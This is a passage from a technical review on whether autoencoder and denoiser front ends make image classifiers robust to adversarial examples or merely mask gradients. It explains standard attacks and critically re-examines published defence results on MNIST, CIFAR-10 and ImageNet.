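# Do autoencoder front ends make classifiers robust to adversarial examples, or only mask gradients?

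## How an autoencoder front end works and how it is attacked

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". Someone who changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice can often make the network return a wrong label. Many proposed defenses leave the classifier unchanged and put a second network, often an autoencoder or a close relative, in front of it to clean the picture. The system then usually labels more of the altered pictures correctly. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer depends on what the cleaning network computes and how attackers find their pictures.

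### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the tampered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for tiny changes that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. An attacker therefore has to search for the perturbation, and most of this subject concerns how well that search works.

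The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change and makes the network err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines it formally. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small limit ε, the input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The distance is usually the maximum norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε, or the Euclidean length of the change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common limit is ε = 8/255, about 0.031.

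Small perturbations can change a classifier's output substantially, partly because images contain so many pixel values. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear model with a weight vector w over n pixel values. A perturbation η changes the model's output by wᵀη. If no entry of η may exceed ε in absolute value, η = ε·sign(w) increases the output most, by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For fixed ε and m, this increase is proportional to n. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so many changes too small to see can together change the output substantially. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are linear enough for the same effect to occur.

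### The autoencoder as a cleaning stage

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder E turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck, and the decoder D turns that list back into an image. Training needs no labels. It adjusts both networks to reduce a reconstruction loss, typically the squared distance ‖x − D(E(x))‖² between the input image x and its reconstruction. Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, built a small autoencoder for MNIST whose encoder reduces the 784 pixels of a digit to 16 numbers and whose decoder rebuilds all 784. Sixteen numbers cannot hold an arbitrary image, so training favours what digits have in common over stray pixel values.

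A denoising autoencoder has the same parts but a harder task. It learns to reconstruct a clean image x from a corrupted copy x̃, so the loss becomes ‖x − D(E(x̃))‖², and copying the input no longer gives a low loss. Goel corrupted the digits with random noise for 30 passes through the data, then used adversarial examples for two more. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a denoiser by Liao and colleagues that won an adversarial defence competition. Instead of comparing pixels, its loss compares the classifier's raw scores on the clean image with those on the denoised one.

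Goel proposes such a network as a defence on the reasoning that an adversarial perturbation is a sort of noise, which the autoencoder will remove like any other. The comparison is weak because an attacker with access to the denoiser can tailor the perturbation to it, whereas random noise does not depend on the denoiser.

Researchers use the word "autoencoder" loosely, including for networks with no bottleneck. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) uses a denoiser with a skip connection, which carries the input image to the output so that the layers in between only have to compute a correction. Other papers use the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network. In all of these designs, a front end f maps an image to an image, a backbone classifier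 h labels the result, and the composite model computes h(f(x)). The designers usually train h beforehand and leave it unchanged.

### The gradient of the composite model

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Let L(h(f(x)), y) be the composite model's loss on an image x with true label y. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ L(h(f(x)), y) = J_f(x)ᵀ · g, where g = ∇_z L(h(z), y) at z = f(x).

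J_f(x) is the front end's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, which shows how much each output pixel value changes when an input pixel value changes slightly. For CIFAR-10 it is 3,072 by 3,072. The vector g is the backbone's gradient, evaluated at the cleaned image f(x), not at x.

The same matrix determines what the front end removes. For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J_f(x)δ, so the front end removes δ to the extent that J_f(x)δ is small. Goel's bottleneck passes everything through 16 numbers, so the Jacobian has rank at most 16. At any given digit, a very small step along at least 768 of the 784 independent directions in pixel space therefore leaves the cleaned picture unchanged. A perturbation computed without regard to the autoencoder will tend to lie largely along those directions, and the front end removes that part. But the composite gradient J_f(x)ᵀg lies entirely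 within the few remaining dimensions, so an attacker who differentiates through the autoencoder gets directions that survive the cleaning. The width of the bottleneck does not determine whether a step of size ε along them is enough to fool the backbone.

A front end can also enlarge a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked APE-GAN, a front end built from a GAN generator. The adversarial examples were a mean distance of 4.3 from the original images before cleaning and 5.8 after it.

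The transposed Jacobian can also make an attack fail. If its entries are zero, unstable or uninformative, the product J_f(x)ᵀg doesn't give the attack a useful direction, even though adversarial examples may well exist within ε. This failure is called gradient masking, and a front end need not cause it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that when a front end is smooth and differentiable, computing the gradient through the whole system is often enough to defeat it.

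A small input gradient can occur either because the front end removes perturbations or because it only masks the gradient. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by gᵀJ_f(x)δ, the composite gradient multiplied by δ, so a front end that cancels every small perturbation also has a small input gradient. The two cases differ in how the loss changes over the whole distance ε, and a derivative at a single point gives little information about that.

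### The attacks

In the formulas below, L(x) is short for the composite loss L(h(f(x)), y). An attacker who ignores the front end uses L(h(x), y) instead.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the linear argument to the loss and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x)).

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation per example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), it made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.25. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible attack, so withstanding it is only weak evidence that a model is robust.

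Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and after each one pulls the image back inside the limit:

xₙ₊₁ = proj(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ))),

where proj moves any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Attackers often start from several random points within the limit and keep the result with the highest loss. Boytsov and colleagues used 50 steps and five starts as their standard setting. Carlini and colleagues put the usual number of steps to convergence at under 100 or under 1,000 for ε = 8/255, and advise anyone in doubt to double the number and see whether more attacks succeed.

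The Carlini-Wagner attack asks how small a perturbation can be and still produce a chosen wrong label t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), 0),

where Zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i and a binary search sets the constant c. The second term falls to zero once t has the highest score, and from then on only the size of the change matters. To include a front end, the attacker evaluates the scores at f(x′). With no cap on the perturbation the attack should always succeed in the end, so the informative result is the average distance. The share of images whose distance exceeds ε gives accuracy under attack at that ε.

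Transfer attacks need no access to the target's gradients. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on six MNIST models and found that examples made for one model caused error rates of 2% to 87.1% on the others. One of the six was a classifier on top of an autoencoder's encoder. Examples made for the other five models caused it 2% to 34.4% error, while examples made for it caused 100%. That classifier is not a front end as defined here, but the same gap between transferred and direct attacks appears throughout the literature on front ends. The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and the backbone without its front end can be a poor substitute for h(f(x)).

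Query attacks run the target itself and use only its outputs. Some estimate the gradient from differences. Changing one pixel value at a time takes two runs per value, or 6,144 runs for a single CIFAR-10 gradient, so Boytsov and colleagues moved pixels in blocks. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which moves all pixels at once along a random vector v with entries of +1 and −1 and averages

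[L(x + av) − L(x − av)] / (2a) · v

over many such vectors, a being a small step. Other query attacks, such as Square, are random searches that keep whatever change helps. Runs of more than 100,000 queries are not unusual, according to Carlini and colleagues. Their merit here is that the front end takes part in every query while its Jacobian never enters the calculation.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, repairs the gradient instead of avoiding it. The attacker runs the real front end forwards but replaces its derivative with that of a simpler function. In the commonest version the simpler function is the identity, on the grounds that a denoiser returns nearly the picture it receives. The Jacobian drops out of the chain rule and leaves

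∇ₓL(x) ≈ ∇_z L(h(z), y) at z = f(x).

The forward pass must still run the real defence, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also stresses. When Athalye and colleagues used the simpler function in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and became many times weaker against another. Attackers also use BPDA when an exact gradient exists but takes too much time and memory to compute. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) applies it for this reason to diffusion models, which clean an image over many steps. The approximation may be poor for true autoencoders, because f(x) can be close to x even when J_f(x) is far from the identity. An autoencoder with a 16-number bottleneck may reproduce digits well and still have a Jacobian far from the identity, in which case the exact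 gradient could work better for the attack.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with front ends that behave differently on each run. A single gradient then reflects one random draw r, so the attacker averages over N of them,

(1/N) · Σᵣ ∇ₓ L(h(fᵣ(x)), y),

and takes a step along the average. EOT combines readily with PGD or with BPDA.

AutoAttack is a widely used package that runs several self-tuning gradient attacks, mostly variants of PGD, together with the Square query attack.

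### What the attacker knows

Any of these formulas can be a strong or weak test of a front end, depending on what the attacker has available.

| Attacker | Knows that a front end is in use | Knows the backbone's weights | Knows the front end's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | no | yes | no |
| Grey-box | yes | yes | no |
| White-box | yes | yes | yes |

An oblivious attacker computes g at x and leaves out J_f. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker and treat resistance to one as a bare minimum. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender should assume that the design is public and keep secret only what is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. A white-box attacker knows the distribution of those numbers but not their values in advance.

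Keeping an autoencoder's weights secret, as in the grey-box setting, may add little robustness. MagNet, a defence that combines autoencoder front ends with detectors, was claimed to be robust only against attackers who lacked the autoencoders' weights. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders, searched for examples that fooled all of them, and tested these on a MagNet whose autoencoders they had not used in the search. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10 it needed a mean distortion of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the unprotected classifier.

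Authors do not always use the labels in this way. Uesato and colleagues point out that the "white-box" evaluation Liao and colleagues published for their denoiser was a transfer attack from the undefended backbone, which counts as oblivious in the table. Even an attacker who knows every weight may fail by running PGD with default settings against a defence that masks gradients. This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which are designed to break the particular defence.

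### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no change within the limit causes an error. Measuring it directly would mean checking every allowed change. An 8-bit CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which gives as many as 17 to the power 3,072 candidates. An attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. If it finds an error, the image is not robust, but if it finds none, the image counts as correct even if an untried candidate would cause an error. Accuracy under attack can therefore overstate true robust accuracy but never understate it.

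Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured by a given attack its "obscurity" to that attack. They reproduced Liao and colleagues' denoiser on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a perturbation limit of 2/255. The system scored 75% under the transfer attack from the bare backbone. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, with the same limit, accuracy fell to 0%. Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore only an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack. A better attack can lower that bound, and so can combining several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it is classified correctly under all of them. A guarantee of robustness requires a mathematical proof, no matter how many attacks have failed.

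### Three explanations for a higher score

In Goel's experiment on digits, adding the autoencoder raised the classifier's accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 from 23% to 84% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by three points. The improvement under attack is compatible with three explanations. The autoencoder may remove FGSM's perturbation and others of that size, bringing f(x′) close enough to f(x) for the backbone to give the right label. It may instead mask the gradient, so that the attacker computed J_f(x)ᵀg and got a useless direction, although damaging perturbations of that size existed. Or the attack may have ignored the front end and targeted h(x) when the system was computing h(f(x)). Goel does not say whether the attack's gradients passed through the autoencoder.

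An autoencoder can both remove perturbations and mask gradients. A narrow bottleneck may actually remove most of a perturbation computed on the backbone alone, because the attack didn't include the front end. If the same autoencoder has uninformative derivatives, a white-box PGD attack will fail too. The system will then look robust under both tests, even though a query attack or BPDA could still break it.

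## The case that autoencoders remove the perturbation

The argument that an autoencoder removes the perturbation starts from where natural images lie in pixel space. Nearly every setting of a digit image's 784 pixel values looks like static. Researchers assume that actual digits fill only a thin set within that space, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions. Meng and Chen (2017) build the defence in *MagNet* on this assumption. On their account, an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the manifold, where the classifier had no training data and errs easily. An autoencoder trained only on natural images has learned roughly where the manifold is, so it maps the altered image to a nearby point on it. The classifier then receives an almost clean image and labels it correctly.

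Most of the evidence for this argument comes from perturbations computed on a classifier without an autoencoder, which are a small, unrepresentative subset of the perturbations within ε.

### Whether natural images lie on a thin set

Meng and Chen present the low dimension of natural images as speculation among researchers and don't measure it. Nobody can write down the manifold of photographs, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. A font, a letter and six numbers therefore determine all 784 pixels of an image. For real pictures they had to approximate the manifold, using either a generative model or an image's nearest neighbours in the dataset, so those results are only as good as the approximation.

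### Whether perturbations leave it

Stutz and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers with projected gradient descent, using a limit of 0.3 per pixel, 40 steps and five random starts. For each adversarial letter, they searched for the closest image their generator could produce. That image was almost always the original letter, so the perturbation pointed nearly straight out of the manifold. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they fitted a flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result, though they call the surface a crude approximation of the manifold.

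This is good evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it doesn't show much that is specific to adversarial perturbations, since random perturbations mostly leave it too. A random perturbation of a 784-pixel letter would have only about 9% of its length along the six directions in which the letter can shift, shear, scale or turn. Any attack that ignores the manifold will mostly move off it, because most directions lead off it.

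Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. To find them, Stutz and colleagues encoded an image as a short list of numbers, changed each number by up to 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. They used a separate generative model for each class to keep the true label the same. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. But even a perfect projection onto the manifold would leave them unchanged, and the classifier would still get them wrong.

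On-manifold adversarial examples behaved like ordinary test errors. When Stutz and colleagues raised the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. A better backbone, rather than a front end, would therefore help against on-manifold examples.

Two other papers looked for such examples directly. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), the task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. The attack rescales the point to its original length after every step, which keeps it on its sphere, so its true class cannot change. The attack still found errors. But a sphere's surface has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, so it is a poor model of a thin set. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher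 attack rates for approximately on-manifold examples than for off-manifold ones, which seems to contradict the difficulty Stutz and colleagues had. The conflict may come from the limits chosen. A limit on the latent code has no fixed equivalent in pixels, so neither result gives the share of images with an on-manifold error within a given ε.

This line of work has also relied on easy data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that earlier studies of off-manifold perturbations used synthetic data and small datasets such as EMNIST and the face dataset CelebA.

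The larger problem is that Stutz and colleagues attacked classifiers that had no autoencoder in front. They explain their result by saying that leaving the manifold should be the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier. With a good autoencoder in front, it no longer is, and the gradient of the combined model runs along the manifold instead. On-manifold examples were harder to find, so a front end might force the attacker to make larger changes, but these experiments cannot show how much larger.

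### Whether the autoencoder maps inputs back

There is a theoretical reason to expect a denoising autoencoder to move images towards the manifold. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, cite a result by Alain and colleagues about an autoencoder r trained to undo Gaussian noise of variance σ². If training is optimal, then as σ shrinks to zero,

(r(x) − x)/σ² → ∂ log p(x)/∂x,

where p is the probability density of natural images. The correction that the autoencoder applies thus points in the direction in which images become more probable. Lamb and colleagues add that this may fail far from the manifold, because training rarely samples such points. Stronger training noise extends the autoencoder's reach but blurs its picture of the data.

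An autoencoder can make an image more probable without moving it back to the original. When Stutz and colleagues recovered the original letters, they held the font and the letter fixed at their true values during the search. A front end has no access to the true class, so if a perturbed 3 lies closer to the 8s than to the other 3s, the autoencoder may well return an 8.

An "almost clean" output can still be misclassified if enough of the perturbation remains in the directions to which the backbone is sensitive.

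### A linear example

A two-pixel example shows the real gain a front end can provide. Suppose the front end f keeps the first pixel and sets the second to zero, so that f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0). Let the natural input be (2, 0), which f leaves unchanged. The backbone computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and chooses the label by its sign, so the L2 distance from an input x to its decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖.

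With weights (1, 3), the score is 2 and the distance to the boundary is 2/√10, or about 0.63. The shortest perturbation that reaches it is (−0.2, −0.6), mostly along the second axis. With f in place, the second axis has no effect, so the composite score is x₁. The boundary is then x₁ = 0, and the attacker has to move the input a distance of 2.

With weights (3, 1), the bare classifier's score is 6 and its distance is 6/√10, about 1.90. The front end again raises the distance to 2, an improvement of only about 0.1.

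The attacker has exact gradients, and following them leads to the nearest point on the boundary, so the gain is real and doesn't come from gradient masking. Its size is ‖w‖/‖Pw‖, where Pw is the part of the weight vector along the directions f keeps. That ratio is 3.16 for weights (1, 3) and 1.05 for weights (3, 1), so the front end helps to the extent that the classifier relied on directions the front end discards. Setting the backbone's second weight to zero would give the same gain without a front end.

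An oblivious attacker would measure a bigger gain than the true one, because f deletes part of every step.

| Weights | Distance without f | Distance with f, white-box | Distance with f, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.63 | 2.00 | 6.32 |
| (3, 1) | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

The oblivious test reports the square of the actual improvement. For weights (1, 3), it gives a tenfold increase in distance, but the distance only grew by a factor of 3.16.

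However, if the discarded directions carry information about the class, the front end removes that information along with the perturbation. For example, a natural input at (−1, 1) has a score of 2 under weights (1, 3), but a score of −1 once f has removed its second value, so its label flips without any attack.

### What reconstruction keeps

Discarded directions may well carry such information, because a reconstruction loss doesn't use labels. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) start from the linear case. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error learns the same thing as principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. To test how useful those directions are for classification, they trained and tested a network on images from TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs.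 Accuracy was 45% when the images were reduced to the high-variance directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they were reduced to the low-variance directions, which explain only 20%.

Nonlinear autoencoders also learned the high-variance directions first, and learned the ones most useful for classification only after long training. According to Balestriero and LeCun's proofs, adding Gaussian noise to the inputs doesn't fix this, although hiding parts of the image can.

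A photograph classifier may resemble the one with weights (1, 3) in the two-pixel example, relying heavily on directions that a narrow autoencoder would drop. If so, a front end could add real robustness but also lower clean accuracy considerably. This is only an inference, because Balestriero and LeCun ran no attacks. They also found an exception that is relevant to much of the literature on front ends. For images without a background, reconstruction and classification agree well even when the autoencoder compresses the image to a fifth as many numbers. The agreement weakens with backgrounds, higher resolution and more classes, so an autoencoder that barely reduces accuracy on MNIST digits may reduce it a lot on photographs.

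### The structure-to-signal autoencoder

Letting the classifier influence what the autoencoder keeps can reduce that drawback. Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, did this for ImageNet. They first trained a large convolutional autoencoder to reconstruct about 100 million photographs. Then they froze its encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder, using the classification loss backpropagated through a fixed, pretrained classifier. The decoder therefore learns to output the information the classifier uses, while the encoder is never trained on labels. Folz and colleagues expected gradients at the input to reflect edges and other structure, and to contain little class information that an attacker could use.

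Folz and colleagues tested the system on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with two backbones, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. In the white-box tests, the attacker differentiated through both the autoencoder and the classifier. The attacks were FGSM, 100 steps of Carlini-Wagner, and ten steps of the basic iterative method, which is close to PGD without a random start. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 under the basic iterative method. In the last column, the attacker used gradients from ResNet-50 alone, and the researchers then passed the finished images through the autoencoder.

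| Largest change per pixel | ResNet-50 alone | Plain autoencoder, white-box | Fine-tuned decoder, white-box | Fine-tuned decoder, gradients from ResNet-50 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.03% | 72.07% | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| 5/255 | 0.10% | 45.11% | 62.05% | 2.65% |
| 10/255 | 0.05% | 31.29% | 53.64% | 0.44% |
| 20/255 | 0.02% | 18.32% | 41.21% | 0.08% |

Judged by the white-box columns alone, this would be an impressive defence. It lowers clean accuracy by one point and keeps 62% of images correct at a limit where the classifier alone fails almost completely. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack at its lowest setting, accuracy fell further, to 36.66%, but the average change was about ten times as large as the one that defeated ResNet-50 alone.

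The last column contradicts the claim, because an attacker who ignored the autoencoder reduced accuracy to 2.65% within the same limit. True robust accuracy at 5/255 therefore cannot exceed 2.65%, and the white-box test overstated it by at least 59 points. The autoencoder did not remove the perturbation, since images made for the bare classifier still fooled the backbone after passing through it. Folz and colleagues explain that the perturbation survives because they trained the decoder to preserve whatever the classifier uses, which is what a perturbation computed from the classifier's own gradients consists of. The plain autoencoder did no better, with 0.73% accuracy under the same test. They chose that very large network because it reproduces images almost exactly, so these results do not show what a narrow bottleneck would do.

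The autoencoder cleaned up some very small perturbations. Under FGSM with a change of 0.5/255, ResNet-50 alone had 23.49% accuracy, and passing the same images through the fine-tuned autoencoder first raised this to 54.46%. At 8/255, the autoencoder raised accuracy only from 8.02% to 11.67%.

Any white-box attacker can run the bare-gradient attack as it stands, although Folz and colleagues treat it as hypothetical, a stand-in for a way around the defence that nobody had yet found. In a later version of the paper, they instead took the backbone's gradient at the reconstructed image, which amounts to BPDA with the identity, and the defended models again behaved like undefended ones.

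Folz and colleagues nevertheless deny that the defence works by obfuscating gradients. They argue that the system is differentiable from end to end, that it contains no randomness, and that shrinking the gradient does not weaken attacks that use only its sign. These points are correct, but a smooth, stable and sufficiently large gradient can still point in a direction that doesn't help an attacker, and they conclude that the changed gradients are useless to one. Since adversarial examples exist well within the limit, this is gradient masking in the sense used here. Their gradient measurements fit that reading. On a scale where identical maps score 1, the gradient-magnitude maps of ResNet-50 with and without the autoencoder scored only 0.17. However, this comparison leaves out the gradients' signs, which are all that FGSM and the basic iterative method use.

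### Fortified Networks

Lamb and colleagues moved the autoencoder inside the classifier. They reason that a network's deeper layers represent images in a simpler form, where the manifold is flatter and departures from it are easier to detect. A "fortified" layer takes the hidden values h, adds Gaussian noise n, and passes on D(E(h + n)) in place of h. This is not a front end as defined here, because the denoiser sits between layers and all the weights train together. Training also includes adversarial examples. One loss trains each autoencoder to reconstruct clean hidden values from noisy ones, and another trains it to recover the clean values from those that an adversarial image produces.

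All the attacks below were white-box except the transfer test, in which the attacker trained a small substitute network on the target's predictions and computed FGSM examples against the substitute. The baseline in each row is a network with adversarial training but no fortified layers.

| Dataset | Attack | Baseline | Fortified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 96.36% | 97.97% |
| MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 96.98% | 98.09% |
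| MNIST | FGSM, transfer | 93.83% | 97.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 77.90% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 79.34% | 81.80% |

The white-box gains are between one and two and a half points, and other results in the paper make it doubtful that denoising caused them. When the autoencoder learned only from clean data, without the loss on adversarial examples, the MNIST score under FGSM was 96.46%, practically the same as the baseline. According to the manifold argument, learning from clean data should be enough. In the transfer test, a network with the extra layers but neither reconstruction loss scored 96.98%, which accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. With a different activation function, plain adversarial training reached 99.2% under FGSM on MNIST, higher than the fortified network, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that their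 baselines had been too weak. An autoencoder placed on the input pixels, the arrangement closest to a front end, reached 79.77% on CIFAR-10, less than half a point above the baseline.

Lamb and colleagues checked for masking in two ways. Without masking, a transfer attack should not beat a white-box attack, and on MNIST the two left nearly the same accuracy, 97.82% and 97.97%. An attack with no effective limit should also succeed completely, and on Fashion-MNIST accuracy did fall to zero as ε grew. These results make severe masking of the kind Folz and colleagues found unlikely, but they don't rule out a milder form, which could explain a gain of one or two points. Each network also faced the same attack, with the same settings, in training and testing, and on CIFAR-10 the only attack was the one-step FGSM. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a benefit only in combination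 with adversarial training, and that an autoencoder trained on clean data alone could not stop on-manifold examples. All the figures given here for the two defences come from their designers, not from independent tests.

### A denoiser's separate contribution

In *Denoised Internal Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) give a cleaner measure of what a denoiser adds, though only on MNIST. Their system passes a digit through a denoising autoencoder and then through ten autoencoders, one per class, each trained to reproduce digits of its class and output black for all others. It picks the class whose autoencoder gives the brightest output relative to its input. They tested the system with and without the denoiser against 42 attacks, counting an image as correct only if every attack of a given type failed.

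| Limit | Attack | Without denoiser | With denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in the maximum norm | PGD | 70% | 85% |
| 0.3 in the maximum norm | all 12 attacks | 0% | 8% |
| 1.5 in the L2 norm | PGD | 95% | 94% |
| 1.5 in the L2 norm | all 22 attacks | 51% | 66% |

In the maximum norm, the high PGD scores mostly did not reflect real robustness. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the system already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, cut accuracy with the denoiser from 85% to 9%. In the L2 norm, the denoiser gave no benefit against PGD but added 15 points of accuracy against the 22 attacks combined. Weak gradients are unlikely to explain that gain, because the set included attacks that search along the decision boundary as well as attacks that follow gradients from the original image. However, the images were digits without backgrounds,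 where an autoencoder can discard most directions in pixel space and lose little that identifies the class.

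## A 2020 experiment designed to rule out gradient masking

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, accept that denoising front ends often mask gradients, but claim that a plain autoencoder raises accuracy under attack for a different reason. They checked for masking in several ways, then tested what the other reason might be. The checks make severe masking unlikely, but they also show almost no robustness on CIFAR-10.

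### The white-box results

The front end is a small convolutional autoencoder. Its encoder has three convolution layers and two pooling layers, which shrink the image's height and width, and its decoder enlarges the result to full size. Kim and colleagues trained it to minimize squared reconstruction error and mention no added noise. They don't give the number of channels, so the bottleneck's size is unknown. The backbone classifiers were LeNet5, a small network used for MNIST, and VGG16, a larger one used for CIFAR-10. In every white-box attack, the gradient passed through both the backbone and the autoencoder.

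| Dataset | Attack | Largest change per pixel | Backbone alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | – | 98.23% | 98.33% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 20/255 | 69.94% | 88.98% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 80/255 | 2.16% | 50.24% |
| MNIST | PGD | 20/255 | 30.63% | 71.24% |
| MNIST | PGD | 80/255 | 0.00% | 2.45% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | no limit | 8.50% | 9.40% |
| MNIST | DeepFool | no limit | 0.88% | 37.67% |
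| CIFAR-10 | none | – | 89.67% | 88.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 5/255 | 24.51% | 30.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 10/255 | 15.24% | 21.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 5/255 | 2.58% | 5.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 10/255 | 0.19% | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | no limit | 9.70% | 10.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | no limit | 8.20% | 9.40% |

The autoencoder raised accuracy in every row with an attack, but under PGD only the MNIST result at 20/255 is impressive. At 80/255, close to the common MNIST limit of 0.3, the system classified only 2.45% of digits correctly under PGD. On CIFAR-10, its true robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 is at most the 5.14% measured at 5/255, because true robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows. Athalye and colleagues report 47% at about 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training (training on fresh PGD examples).

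FGSM greatly overstates the autoencoder's robustness. On MNIST at 80/255, accuracy was 50.24% under FGSM and 2.45% under PGD, so for at least 47% of the digits a damaging perturbation existed that FGSM's single step missed. PGD may have missed some too, and Kim and colleagues don't report its number of steps, step size or restarts. These omissions hardly matter on CIFAR-10, where PGD succeeded on almost every image, but a longer attack might well lower the 71.24% on MNIST.

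### The attacks without a limit

The Carlini-Wagner rows provide very little evidence about robustness. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack should eventually succeed on every image, and Kim and colleagues don't report how much distortion it needed. The results could be the same whether the autoencoder doubled the necessary distortion or halved it. The remaining 8% to 11% accuracy probably reflects the attack's settings, since the backbones alone scored nearly as high as the composite models.

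DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats. On MNIST, accuracy under this attack was 37.67% with the autoencoder and 0.88% without it. Kim and colleagues count this as robustness to a stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues would instead see a sign that the attack isn't working properly, because an attack with unlimited distortion should always succeed. The PGD result supports their reading, since PGD found adversarial examples within 80/255 for all but 2.45% of the digits. DeepFool therefore missed a nearby adversarial example for at least 35% of the digits. It may have run out of iterations, or the autoencoder may have made the gradients misleading for this kind of step, which would be a mild form of the masking that Kim and colleagues wanted to exclude.

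### The transfer test

If a defence masks its gradients, an attacker may do better with gradients from another model. Kim and colleagues therefore computed FGSM and PGD examples on substitute models and submitted them to the target. One kind of substitute had a different design from the backbone, a LeNet-like network for MNIST and a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. The other kind copied the target's architecture, including the autoencoder where the target had one. They added this kind because an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction might by itself weaken perturbations computed on a different architecture.

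| Dataset, attack and limit | Different design, backbone alone | Different design, with autoencoder | Same architecture, backbone alone | Same architecture, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, 20/255 | 96.53% | 97.07% | 92.46% | 96.24% |
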